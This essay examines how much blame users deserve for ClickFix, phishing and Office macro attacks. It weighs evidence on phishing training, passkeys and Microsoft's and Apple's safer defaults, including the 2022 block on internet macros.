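Self-XSS puts the account on one website at risk, whereas ClickFix can give an attacker control of the whole computer. ClickFix also undermines the claim that people are extremely unlikely to run a stranger's code. In an April 2025 campaign, visitors to sites offering free or pirated films opened scam pages when they pressed "play", and one of those pages used ClickFix. The advertising network behind the campaign could send tens of thousands of visitors, perhaps hundreds of thousands, to scam pages in a single day.

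### How large a share of attacks?

The most quoted figure comes from Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report (Microsoft, 2025), in which ClickFix was the most common way attackers got in, at 47% of attacks. That figure covers only notifications from Defender Experts, a monitoring service that Microsoft sells. The report gives separate figures from Microsoft's incident response team, which customers call in after a break-in. Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning* cites figures from the antivirus company ESET, and Capstone Technologies Group's *Huntress Managed ESPM Attack Reduction Disrupts ClickFix PowerShell Abuse* cites figures from the security company Huntress.

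| Who counted | Figure | What it covers | What the firm sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Defender Experts | ClickFix 47%, phishing 35%, software vulnerabilities 1% | Ways in, among attacks in the service's notifications | The monitoring service |
| Microsoft, incident response | Social engineering 10%, phishing 6%, attacks on public-facing software 11%, unknown 20% | Ways in, among cases the team investigated | Help after a break-in |
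| ESET | Up more than 500% in the first half of 2025, second only to phishing | ClickFix activity | Antivirus software |
| Huntress | 31% | Alerts tied to ClickFix-style abuse of PowerShell | A block on the Run dialog |

These firms all sell some form of protection, so their figures aren't independent. That doesn't make them false, since security firms are also the ones in a position to see the attacks. The larger problem is that the figures cover different things. Software flaws account for 1% of one Microsoft list and 11% of the other, so the two lists must cover very different sets of attacks.

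The incident response figures are the better guide to serious break-ins, but they don't show ClickFix separately. If every ClickFix case were counted under social engineering or phishing, ClickFix's share could not exceed 16%, though some cases may be among the fifth with no known way in, or under another heading. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that almost half of intrusions begin with ClickFix. ESET's 500% is a growth rate, which gives no share without a starting point.

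In the takeaways from its latest report, Microsoft (2026) calls people "a heavily exploited initial-access path" and mentions "ClickFix-style social engineering", but gives no percentage for it there. Even without the 47% figure, the evidence is enough to show that many people paste the command, which is what matters for judging a user.

### What Microsoft and Apple changed

Microsoft has mostly asked organisations to protect themselves by teaching staff about the trick and disabling the Run dialog for people who don't need it. Krebs on Security's *ClickFix* (2025) explains that administrators can use Group Policy, a Windows management tool, to stop the keyboard shortcut from opening the dialog. This is useful in a company with an IT department, but few people at home will change such a setting.

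Microsoft has since rebuilt the dialog. *The new Run dialog* (2026), published in May, introduced the new version as an option in test builds of Windows. The announcement covers its appearance, its speed and a shortcut to the user's own folder, but mentions no guard against pasted commands. While studying how people used the old dialog, Microsoft confirmed that some paste text into it and copy it out again just to remove the formatting, without running anything. A warning on every paste would interrupt them for no reason.

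Protecting only the Run dialog would not be enough, because Task Manager and the address field in Windows File Explorer can also run commands. Windows Terminal's multi-line warning may have discouraged earlier attackers, but attackers returned to Terminal in 2026. SecurityWeek's *ClickFix Attack Uses Windows Terminal to Evade Detection* reports a campaign that told victims to open Terminal directly instead of using the Run dialog.

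A narrower guard looks feasible, though. text/plain points out that Chrome-based browsers and Firefox already attach the source address to text copied from the web. A Windows program could read that address and warn only about text from an untrusted site. People who paste their own notes would see no warning, and the warning should stay rare enough to be worth reading.

Apple chose something close to this. In macOS 26.4, released in March, it added an alert headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked", which it explained in a support document in June, according to MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026). Apple's *Terminal and script protections* says the alert appears only if the user hasn't opened Terminal, the Mac's command program, for more than 30 days, the Mac has no common programming tools on it, and the text comes from one of a set of apps that includes popular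 browsers and messaging apps. New Macs have a 24-hour grace period so that people can set them up undisturbed.

Like Google, Apple uses past behaviour to guess who can understand a command. The guess can be wrong, because someone who followed a harmless tutorial last week has opened Terminal recently and so won't see the alert. Those who do see it can choose "Paste Anyway".

Apple added a separate check for commands that it recognises as dangerous. When someone pastes a command into any terminal program, the Mac monitors what the command starts and stops the process if it contacts an internet address on a list of known malicious ones. According to Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*, the alert has no "Paste Anyway" button, but users who think the block is a mistake can report it. Apple also began scanning AppleScript, a language for automating Macs, for known malware,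 which matters because attackers have turned to Script Editor, where people write and run these scripts.

Neither company needed to decide whose fault the attacks were before acting. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) makes a similar point about ClickFix, arguing for root-cause analysis over what it calls "blamestorming".

### Would a harmless command have looked different?

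To assign blame, it is enough to ask whether the action would have looked different to the user if it had been harmless. In the console it would not, because most people can't read the code, whether it adds a feature or steals an account. The same is true of the Run dialog, where a genuine repair command also looks like a string of unfamiliar words.

People also have good reason to think pasting commands is normal. On a blog about Apple software, Tsai quotes a complaint that search engines, and more recently AI assistants, answer questions about Mac problems with commands to paste instead of explaining which menu to use. Tsai thinks Apple is partly responsible, because it has hidden or moved so many on-screen controls that a command is often simpler to recommend. After fixing a few problems this way, a person learns that pasting a stranger's text works.

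The best objection is that the surroundings give the trick away. No genuine CAPTCHA asks anyone to open the Run dialog, and a reader commenting on the MacRumors article wrote that to use Terminal you "need to know what you're doing". That is fair to a programmer, who has seen many CAPTCHAs and knows what the Run dialog does. Another reader described an older relative who had phoned a fake "Apple Security" number and given out her card details. The reader wrote that for some people "everything on the computer is weird and confusing", so one more odd request doesn't stand out. The question should therefore be what the product's customers could see, and Apple and Microsoft sell to nearly everyone.

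The test also applies to warnings. Apple shows its "Possible malware" alert whatever the pasted text contains, so a safe command from a genuine help page triggers the same alert as a malicious one. Someone who clicks "Paste Anyway" has learned that pasting can be dangerous, but nothing about this particular command, so the click is weaker evidence of an informed choice than it appears. Apple would have a much better case for holding the user to the decision if the alert named the program that the command would download and the site it came from.

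## Ask whether careful users would be enough: phishing

In phishing, an attacker poses as someone the victim trusts, usually by email, to get the victim to reveal a password or open a harmful file. Blaming the user looks fairer here than it did with pasted commands, because a user who checks can often notice that the sender's address is slightly wrong or that the login page's address doesn't belong to the bank. But an employer needs all its staff to check every time, while the attacker writes the emails and may need only one person to miss the signs.

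### The case for training

Employers have long treated falling for phishing as a lapse of attention or a gap in knowledge, and have responded with training. This is reasonable, because email filters can't block every doubtful message without also blocking genuine ones. Some phishing therefore reaches staff, and those who recognise it can catch what the filter missed.

The most common method is embedded training. An employer sends its own staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains what they missed. The idea is that people learn best right after a mistake. In early laboratory studies, volunteers trained this way got better at spotting phishing and remembered the lesson for at least several days. The US Department of Health and Human Services recommends monthly simulated campaigns for medium and large healthcare organisations.

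Supporters also point to the size of the threat. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) cites a US government figure that more than 90% of successful cyberattacks begin with phishing. But according to *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the law firm Mintz's summary of Verizon's annual study, about 31% of data breaches began with attackers exploiting software flaws, which overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in. The two figures can't both be true of the same set of attacks. Phishing is a serious problem, but the 90% figure is a poor reason to spend most of a security budget on it.

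*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies of security training in general. It measured effects in standard deviations so that studies using different scales could be compared. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar predictors of behaviour by 1.02, a large effect. It improved behaviour itself by an estimated 0.36, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.80. Prümmer and colleagues see "a clear inability" to change behaviour, which is too strong, because the range covers everything from slight harm to a large benefit. But a good score on a security quiz is evidently weak evidence that someone will behave safely.

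### Early doubts about blaming users

Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, challenged the belief that people are careless about security by nature. They studied passwords through 139 questionnaire responses and 30 interviews at two companies. Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and one employee said he did so because he had to change his every month. Staff also knew little about how attackers guess passwords. One thought a wife's maiden name would be safe because a stranger was unlikely to guess it.

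Adams and Sasse traced much of this to the security departments, which saw users as a risk and so told them as little as possible. Left to guess, users chose weak passwords, which confirmed the departments' low opinion of them and led to stricter rules that took more effort to follow. At the second company, where threats were obvious, people took exemplary care of their own passwords. Adams and Sasse wanted security departments to explain the threats and design rules that fitted people's work. The study is small, so it is better evidence of how rules can produce careless behaviour than of how often they do.

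Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, went further. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible economic choice, because the advice costs them more than the attack would. Advice is worth following only if

cost of the effort < Δp × H

where Δp is the reduction in a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm to a victim. Everyone pays the cost on the left, every day, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims gain anything.

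Herley put phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 33 cents pays for a little over two and a half minutes. So even advice that prevented all phishing would cost more in users' time than it saved if it took longer than that per year. If all 180 million spent one minute a day checking web addresses, they would use about 1.1 billion hours a year. Herley valued those hours at twice the minimum wage, which gives $15.9 billion, roughly 265 times the losses. Even if true losses were ten times higher, the daily minute would still cost 26 times as much as it could save.

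Checking an address isn't simple, either. Early advice told people to distrust addresses made of numbers, so attackers registered misspelt names, such as "PayPal" with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. When people learned to look for the correct name, attackers put it at the front of a longer address they owned. Users then have to know to read ownership from the right-hand end. Even good rules have exceptions. The Bank of Ireland, for example, ran its online banking at an address that didn't contain the bank's name.

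Herley's calculations apply better to consumers than to employees. They leave out much of the harm to people other than the account holder, whom banks usually repaid. In a hospital, one stolen password may expose thousands of patients, and the employer pays for the time staff spend being careful. Training could be worth far more there, but only if it reduces the number of people who fall for phishing, and an experiment can measure how much it does.

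### The UC San Diego Health trial

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month trial in 2023 at UC San Diego Health. More than 19,500 employees each received one simulated phishing email a month. The trial ran ten campaigns, each with a different email, or "lure".

The organisation randomly divided the staff into five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked a link saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw a lesson, either a page of tips or an interactive exercise with questions. Each lesson came in a general version and a version based on the email the person had just clicked. Within every group, employees received the emails in different orders, so that a drop in clicks caused by an unconvincing email in the final months would not be mistaken for an effect of training.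 Any click counted as a failure, whether or not the person would have gone on to type a password.

All staff also had to take an annual security course, so the trial had no group without it. Ho and colleagues instead compared people by how long ago they had finished the course. If it worked and then wore off, as earlier research on quiz scores suggests, people who had finished it recently should have clicked less, but they did not. This doesn't rule out a small lasting benefit for everyone who has taken the course, but it gives an employer little reason to think that another annual session will help.

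Embedded training did reduce failures, by an average of 1.7 percentage points, or about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. The same result can be reported as 9.5% lower odds of failing, which sounds better. The average covers everyone assigned to training, including those who had never clicked and so had never seen a lesson. That makes it the right figure for an employer, who pays for the whole programme.

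The choice of email mattered far more, as these six of the ten lures show.

| Subject of the email | Control group who clicked | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.44% | 0.97–1.27% |
| Outlook password reset | 1.62% | 1.52–2.41% |
| Building evacuation | 11.67% | 8.25–9.32% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.39% | 16.37–20.07% |
| Dress code | 29.96% | 26.88–27.41% |
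| Vacation policy | 31.02% | 29.85–31.99% |

Training cut clicks on the account email by about two-thirds but made almost no difference to the vacation email. Perhaps lessons work best on emails that resemble their examples. An email about vacation looks like ordinary business, and an employee who reads it promptly is doing what the employer normally wants. Across all groups, 1.82% of recipients fell for the least effective lure and 30.80% for the most effective. In their talk *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, Dameff and Mirian (2025), two of the trial's researchers, sum this up as "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate" and argue that employers should stop punishing staff who fail.

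Employees who avoided one phishing email could still fall for a later one. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth month. Hundreds avoided seven emails and then fell for the last one.

### Did interactive lessons work?

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed only 24% of them. But people who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who had been given the same kind of lesson and hadn't finished one.

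The trial assigned people at random to a type of lesson, but they decided for themselves whether to complete it, so the results don't show that employers should make everyone finish. Conscientious people may be more likely both to finish a quiz and to check a suspicious email. If so, they would have clicked less often even if the quiz had taught them nothing.

Ho and colleagues offer a reason to think that the interactive lesson itself helped. If conscientious people were the whole explanation, those who finished the page of tips should also have done better, but each additional page of tips that someone completed was associated with about 18% higher odds of failing later. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle the matter. Finishing the interactive version meant answering every question, whereas finishing the tips meant scrolling down and pressing a button, so different kinds of people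 may have finished each version. Also, only people who kept failing could complete several lessons. A fair test would have to change how many people finish, for example by requiring a randomly chosen half to do so.

The trial covers one organisation, and its control group may have learned something from the odd error page. Proofpoint, which supplied the embedded lessons, acknowledges that large evaluations with control groups have found almost no benefit. It attributes this only partly to the difference between laboratories and workplaces.

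### Evidence from other workplaces

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), from ETH Zurich, reports an earlier trial with 14,733 employees of a large company, who received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Half of them were shown a voluntary training page if they fell for one. That half clicked more often, 3,593 times against 3,087. A later survey suggested why. Of the respondents who remembered the page, 43% said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

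The same experiment tested a change to the email program. Some employees saw a short warning above each simulated email that it looked suspicious. They clicked 1,427 times, 64% fewer than the 3,964 clicks in an equally large group without warnings. Adding a list of reasons for suspicion made no significant difference. The result probably overstates how well the warnings would work in ordinary use, because the company put them only on its test emails. In ordinary use they would also appear on harmless emails, and people might learn to ignore them. Even so, employees saw the warning before they clicked, whereas most of the training page's intended audience saw it too late or not at all.

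Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, returned to the question with 4,554 employees and found that training reduced later clicks, but that an email that only warned of consequences for failing again worked just as well. They think a test reminds people that phishing exists, which helps for a while even if they read nothing. Forcing the most susceptible employees to complete the lesson brought no significant improvement.

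Tóth and colleagues argue for compulsory training. They followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies through 2024. Anyone who failed a simulated phishing email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate was 8.5% in January, before the compulsory lessons began, and averaged 4.2% in the last three months of the year. During hiring periods, new recruits made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of the failures, as one would expect if the programme taught people something.

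The study's weakness is that it had no untrained group for comparison. Failure rates ranged from 0% to 36% across the 31 emails, so a change in the mix of emails could have produced much of the fall, although randomly grouping staff will have reduced that problem. About 70% of those who failed once did not fail again, which Tóth and colleagues credit to immediate feedback, but this is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. Employees received about ten emails each, and the average failure rate was 5.1%. If everyone had a 5.1% chance of failing each email and learned nothing, about 78% of those who failed would have failed only once.

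People who repeatedly click on phishing emails may need a different kind of help. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 19,341 university employees over 17 campaigns. Of those who clicked on one test, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, such as how much pressure their jobs put them under. Better-designed lessons, especially ones that told people how to report an email, could largely remove the rest. Hydari and colleagues conclude that the lasting differences call for continued attention to those employees and for technical protection. Calling these employees careless doesn't protect the organisation, because it will still need people in those jobs.

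### One click among a hundred

Suppose an attacker sends a phishing email to 100 people, and each has a 2% chance of falling for it, which is about the failure rate for the weakest lures at UC San Diego Health. The chance that all 100 resist is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of catching at least one person. In general, this probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* recipients who each fail with probability *p*.

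| Each person's chance of failing | 20 recipients | 100 recipients | 500 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 33% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 5% | 22% |

Halving the failure rate from 2% to 1% would be an excellent result for any training programme. With 100 recipients, it lowers the attacker's chance of success from 87% to 63%, and the attacker can restore the original odds by emailing 200 people. To keep the chance below about 5% with 100 recipients, each person would have to fail no more than once in 2,000 emails. In the San Diego trial, people failed even the least effective lure at about 35 times that rate.

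The benefit of halving the rate at which people fall for phishing depends on the kind of harm. If each victim loses their own money, total losses also fall by about half, and training that achieved this might well be worthwhile. But if one stolen password is enough to get into the company's network, halving the rate barely reduces the chance of a break-in at a large organisation, because at least one person is still likely to be fooled.

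The calculation assumes that people fail independently. Colleagues who warn each other make that assumption false, which helps the employer. In the first Zurich trial, about 10% of the reports of a simulated email arrived within five minutes of its delivery. Suppose a quick report lets the company delete a phishing email after only ten people have read it. At a 2% failure rate, the chance that somebody has fallen for it is then about 18%. Halving everyone's failure rate instead would leave the chance at 63%. This is a good reason to teach people to report phishing. But an employer who punishes failure may lose reports from the people who know best that an attack has succeeded.

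### Why a passkey survives the same mistake

A password works for anyone who knows it, so a person who types it into a fake page gives it to the attacker. A passkey is a login credential that works only at the address of the site it was made for. It is stored on a phone or computer, often with a copy in the owner's cloud account. A security key is a small separate device that does the same job. Signing in takes four steps.

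1. When someone sets up a passkey, their device creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key, labelled with the site's address, and sends the site only the public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them.
2. Each time the person signs in, the site sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser reads the address of the page that is asking and looks for a passkey with a matching label. The owner approves with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device signs the challenge together with the address.
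4. The site checks the signature with the public key, confirms that the address is its own, and lets the person in.

Suppose the victim believes the email, opens a perfect copy of their bank's page and tries to sign in. The browser looks for a passkey that matches the fake address and finds none. The attacker might fetch a live challenge from the real bank and pass it through the fake page, but the browser won't let one site use another site's passkey. Even if it did, the signed message would contain the fake address, and the bank would reject it. The victim has nothing to type or read out that would help the attacker.

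Phishing advice asked people to compare addresses exactly, which is tedious for them but easy for a browser. A password manager that fills in a password only at the right address makes this comparison for its owner, who can still copy the password and paste it into the fake page.

Ho and colleagues suggest that hardware login devices and such password managers are likely to be a better investment than training, though their trial tested neither. UC San Diego's summary of the trial, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, recommends two-factor authentication more generally, which includes weaker methods. Many second factors are codes sent by text message, which a victim can type into a fake page as easily as a password. Others ask the user to approve a login on their phone, and attackers have learned to send these requests repeatedly until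 the user gives in. This trick appeared in 14% of social engineering incidents in Verizon's 2025 report, according to DomainTools.

In 2009, a bank could argue to a phishing victim that reading the address was the only defence available, however badly it worked. Passkeys now check the address automatically, so a bank that could offer them has a weaker excuse for relying on its customers to do it. This is a criticism of the bank's design, but phishing alone seldom gives a finder a vulnerability to report, because the fake page exploits no flaw in the bank's website.

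### What passkeys leave open

Apple, Google and Microsoft have built passkeys into their systems, and many large websites accept them, but usually alongside a password. An attacker can still use a fake page to tell people that passkeys are temporarily unavailable, ask for their password, and use it on the real site. Counting the accounts that can use a passkey therefore overstates how many people are safe from phishing. It would be better to count the accounts where the password no longer works.

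Sites also need a way to let people back in after they lose their devices. If a link in an email or a call to the help desk is enough, an attacker will try that route. The same kinds of tricks that fool customers can fool help desk staff, who handle many more requests. Removing passwords without a good replacement would lock out some customers, so a company has reason to move slowly, particularly if many of its customers own only one device.

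An attacker can also send the victim to the genuine site. If the victim signs in there with a passkey and then approves access for a program the attacker controls, the address is correct and the passkey works as designed. The same is true when malware on the computer waits for the owner to sign in and then takes over the session.

Some phishing doesn't involve stealing a login. A fake invoice works if somebody pays it. Three of the eight emails in the first Zurich trial used an attached file as bait, and the dangerous step was enabling its macros.

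## Ask what a safer default would do: Office macros

A macro is a small program stored inside an Office document. Accountants and office managers use macros to fill in reports or copy figures between spreadsheets, and usually write them in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA). A macro can also download and start other programs, so a criminal who gets one to run can install almost anything on the victim's computer. For about 25 years, the main protection was a warning that left the decision to the user. Since 2022, Microsoft has blocked macros in files from the internet unless someone takes extra steps to allow them. Figures from before and after that change help show how much harm a safer default prevents and how much it only moves elsewhere.

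### Who decided, from Concept to the yellow bar

Concept, the first macro virus, appeared in Word files in late 1995. Ducklin (2022), in *That didn’t last!*, recalls that Microsoft avoided the word "virus" and called it a "prank macro". Microsoft had distributed Concept on a CD-ROM, according to Graham Cluley's *Microsoft rolls back plan to block macros by default*. At the time, Word ran macros without asking, and a macro named AutoOpen ran as soon as someone opened the document. A virus could copy itself into the template that Word loaded at startup, and from there into other documents. People who caught Concept had only opened a document, so they had made no decision that anyone could blame them for.

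Later versions of Office introduced a decision and moved it from one person to another.

| Design | What happened to a macro in an emailed document | Who was expected to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1997 | Word ran it | Nobody |
| Office 97 | A dialog offered to enable or disable macros | The user, before seeing the document |
| Office 2000 | "High" security allowed only signed macros from trusted sources, "Medium" showed the dialog, and "Low" ran everything | Whoever had set the level |
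| Office 2010 | The document opened with macros off, under a yellow bar with an "Enable Content" button | The user, after seeing the document |
| 2016 policy | Administrators could remove the button for files from the internet | The employer's administrator, or the user if the administrator did nothing |
| 2022 default | Office blocked the macro and showed a banner with no button to enable it | Microsoft, unless the user or an administrator overrode it |

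The dialog did not stop Melissa, a virus that spread around the world in 1999 by emailing itself to people in its victims' address books. The security levels were stricter. On "High", Office ignored unsigned macros without asking, but people who needed one had to lower the level, and the change applied to every document they opened afterwards. The yellow bar solved that problem by letting people allow the macros in one file with a click, without changing the setting for others.

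It also gave attackers something easy to ask for. Ducklin describes how they put a message in the document that "explains" which button to press, often with an arrow pointing at it and a believable reason for pressing it. Users could now read the document before deciding, but the attacker had written it. When Microsoft announced the 2022 block, it said that criminals send macros to "end-users who unknowingly enable them" (quoted by Thurrott). By Microsoft's own account, then, these users hadn't made an informed choice, and the click was poor evidence that they had accepted the risk.

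Microsoft had been able to remove the button since 2016, when the administrator policy became available, according to Vumetric's *How to auto block macros in Microsoft Office docs from the internet* (2022). But the policy was off by default (Sophos, 2022), so people still saw the yellow bar unless their employer had found the policy and turned it on. Microsoft's *Block suspicious macros in Office on Windows 10 S* describes one exception, a restricted edition of Windows on which Office blocked internet macros by default for subscribers.

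### The Mark of the Web

Office can't reliably tell a harmful macro from a useful one, since both may open files and start programs. The default introduced in 2022 therefore depends on where the document came from. When someone downloads a file or saves an email attachment, Windows adds a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, that records the file's origin as a numbered zone. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that Office blocks VBA macros in files from zone 3, the internet, but not in files from zone 2, the computer's list of trusted sites.

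Office checks for exceptions before it blocks a macro. It runs the macro if the file is in a folder that the user or an administrator has named a Trusted Location, or if the macro is signed by a publisher the computer already trusts. It follows any policy an administrator has set. It also runs the macro if the user clicked "Enable Content" on that file before the default changed. Otherwise, Office shows a "Security Risk" banner whose only button, "Learn More", opens a help page about the dangers of macros.

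People who still want the macro must find the file in its folder, right-click it, choose Properties, tick "Unblock" on the General tab to remove the label, and open the file again. The steps are easy, and attackers can list them in an email. But victims have to leave the document and use a menu that many have never opened, and the only button they are shown leads to advice from Microsoft.

Some files from the internet don't get the label. Windows can attach it only to files on disks that use NTFS, the usual Windows format, and files downloaded by OneDrive's sync program don't get it. Office may also treat a company's own documents as if they came from the internet if staff reach the company's file server by its IP address instead of its name.

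### Nearly five months from announcement to pause

| Date | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|
| 8 February 2022 | Notified administrators of the new default |
| 12 April | Began the rollout to preview users |
| 6 June | Extended it to the Current Channel, the default source of updates |
| 30 June | Withdrew it from the Current Channel |
| 7 July | Told administrators about the withdrawal |
| 20 July | Announced that the rollout would resume |
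| 27 July | Restarted it in the Current Channel |
| 11 October 2022 to 10 January 2023 | Extended it to the enterprise channels |

The withdrawal began a week before Microsoft (2022) told administrators, according to APH Networks' *Microsoft rolls back blocking Office VBA macros by default*. A customer trying to reproduce the new banner had already noticed it was missing.

Some complaints came from people who sell software built on macros. In *The issue with blocking internet macros by default in Office!* (akountourides, 2022), the owner of a software business told Microsoft on 30 June that the change would hurt the firm and especially its clients. Another developer had been "scrambling" since mid-June to buy a digital certificate for signing macros, and was angry when Microsoft switched the block off without warning just after the firm had paid for one. The Stack's *Microsoft backtracks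 on change to block Office macros, despite security concerns* (2022) also quotes a commenter who thought small and mid-sized businesses would "implode" because they lacked the staff to manage the labels. Others could not find the "Unblock" box, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Rescinds Decision To Block Office Macros* (2022).

These people objected to the short notice, the awkward steps, and a block that also caught files they had good reason to trust. Few of them defended running macros from strangers. In its 20 July message, Microsoft kept the default but responded to the complaints with clearer instructions, including what to do about files on SharePoint, its document-sharing service, or on a network drive.

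Security specialists criticised the pause. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had lost track of how many campaigns against civil society groups had used Office macros. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security researcher, had estimated in February that about a quarter of ransomware attacks began with macros. Even going without the block for almost four weeks mattered for people at that much risk.

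### Does the default explain the 66% fall?

The usual evidence that the block worked is Proofpoint's count of macro campaigns. A campaign here is a set of related malicious emails that the company's researchers have analysed by hand. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reported that macro campaigns fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while campaigns using Windows shortcut files rose by 1,675%.

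For most of those months, hardly anyone had the VBA block. Preview users got it in April, ordinary subscribers had it for about three and a half weeks in June, and the enterprise channels didn't get it until October. So the block itself can explain very little of the decline.

Part of the count concerned Excel 4.0 macros, a different kind that dates from 1992 and stores its commands in spreadsheet cells. Microsoft switched them off by default in versions of Excel that first reached customers in October 2021, and the monthly enterprise version followed in December, according to Redmondmag's *Excel Subscriptions Getting XLM Macro Blocking by Default* (2022). Proofpoint saw almost 700 VBA campaigns in 2021 and nearly as many with Excel 4.0 macros, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. About half the campaigns Proofpoint counted therefore used a kind of macro covered by a default that was in force,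 at least for customers with up-to-date versions.

The Excel change, though, can't explain the fall in VBA campaigns, which was just as steep. Computer Weekly reports just under 70 campaigns for October 2021 and a little over 21 for June 2022, a drop of about 70%. October was busier than the 2021 average of about 58 VBA campaigns a month, but even from that average the fall is about 64%.

The exact figure depends partly on ordinary variation in how much malware attackers send. Proofpoint attributes a jump in Excel 4.0 campaigns in March 2022 to one criminal group, TA542, sending more of its Emotet malware than usual. The group's activity dropped off in April. Because one group can change the total this much, the difference between 66% and, say, 55% means little.

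That leaves the announcement as the most likely cause of the VBA decline. At least ten of the groups Proofpoint tracks started using shortcut files in or after February 2022, the month of the announcement. Fifteen groups used disk-image files during the period, and more than half of them had started after January. Criminals who made a living from macros had a strong reason to find a replacement before the deadline. However, this evidence is only about timing. Criminals also copy one another's successful methods, which could also explain the shift, and there was no similar product with an unchanged default to compare with Office.

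The later figures are better evidence for the default. If criminals had given up macros by chance or in reaction to news coverage, some should have returned to them once the attention faded, but few did. Proofpoint's data up to March 2023 show that macros had "barely made an appearance" that year, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023). IBM (2024) counted emails instead of campaigns and found 93% less spam with malicious VBA documents in 2023 than in 2022, with almost none after late March. Both companies sell security services, but their findings agree even though they counted different things in different sets of email.

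The 1,675% rise in campaigns using shortcut files is large mainly because it started from a small number. A rise of 1,675% multiplies the count by 17.75, so if the figure is exact, the starting count must be a multiple of four. Campaigns using container files and shortcuts together had reached only about 200 by June, so shortcut campaigns probably grew from four to 71 or from eight to 142.

### Where attackers went next

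Container files, which hold other files, were the most direct way around the block. One type is the disk image, or ISO file, which Windows opens as if it were a disc. An ISO downloaded from the internet carried the Mark of the Web, but the spreadsheet inside it did not. Office then treated the spreadsheet as local and showed the old yellow bar, so the attacker could again try to persuade the victim to click. Attackers could also leave out the macro and use the container to deliver a shortcut that ran a command.

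Campaigns that used containers or shortcuts rose from roughly 70 to nearly 200, according to Dataconomy (2022), while VBA campaigns fell by about 50 over the same months. If Excel 4.0 campaigns started near their 2021 average and fell by two-thirds, the two kinds of macro campaign fell by roughly 90 in total, while container and shortcut campaigns rose by about 130. These counts overlap, because a container may hold a document with a macro, and each campaign counts once whatever its size. Still, they are not evidence that criminals were sending less malware in June 2022 than in the previous autumn.

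The substitutes did not last, either.

- An update that Microsoft released in November 2022 dealt with part of what had made ISO files attractive, and the main criminal groups largely stopped using them. By 2023, ISO files made up 3% of the containers and archives IBM saw. IBM thinks email filters were the likely reason, because hardly anyone has a legitimate need to email a disk image.
- HTML smuggling, in which an attached web page assembles malware in the victim's browser, rose sharply from June to October 2022 and again in early 2023. IBM's figure for the whole of 2023 was 96% below the year before.
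- Files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, had a short run in the first three months of 2023. In April, Microsoft blocked the dangerous types of file that people can embed in them, and IBM saw very little of the method afterwards.

Attackers increasingly used web links and PDF attachments containing links, which email filters can't block outright because legitimate emails contain them too. They also returned to a flaw in Office's equation editor that Microsoft had patched in November 2017, relying on organisations that had never installed the patch. Some later turned to ClickFix, which tricks victims into pasting a malicious command themselves.

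Each of the methods that disappeared had few legitimate uses in email, so blocking it disrupted few people. Links and PDFs remain because blocking them would annoy nearly everyone. Someone judging a default should therefore ask how often honest people need the dangerous step in the situation where attackers use it. A company may have thousands of macros but rarely need one that a stranger has emailed.

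### AutoRun: the same fix, first optional and then automatic

Microsoft had tried something similar with AutoRun, a Windows feature that could start a program on a USB stick when someone plugged the stick in. This saved people from having to find the program, but it also helped worms (malicious programs that copy themselves from one computer to another) such as Conficker to spread. Plugging in a colleague's stick could be enough to infect a computer.

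Microsoft's *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009) gave the spread of Conficker as a reason to limit AutoRun in that version. On 25 August 2009, Microsoft also offered the change to Windows XP and Vista users, but they had to download it themselves. Ten months later, in June 2010, infections by malware that used AutoRun peaked at about 1.8 million a month. In February 2011, Microsoft started sending the change through Windows Update. It was at first an optional item with the box unticked, as Microsoft (2011) told Japanese customers, but it soon became automatic. In May 2011, such malware caused a little more than 400,000 infections, according to The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011).

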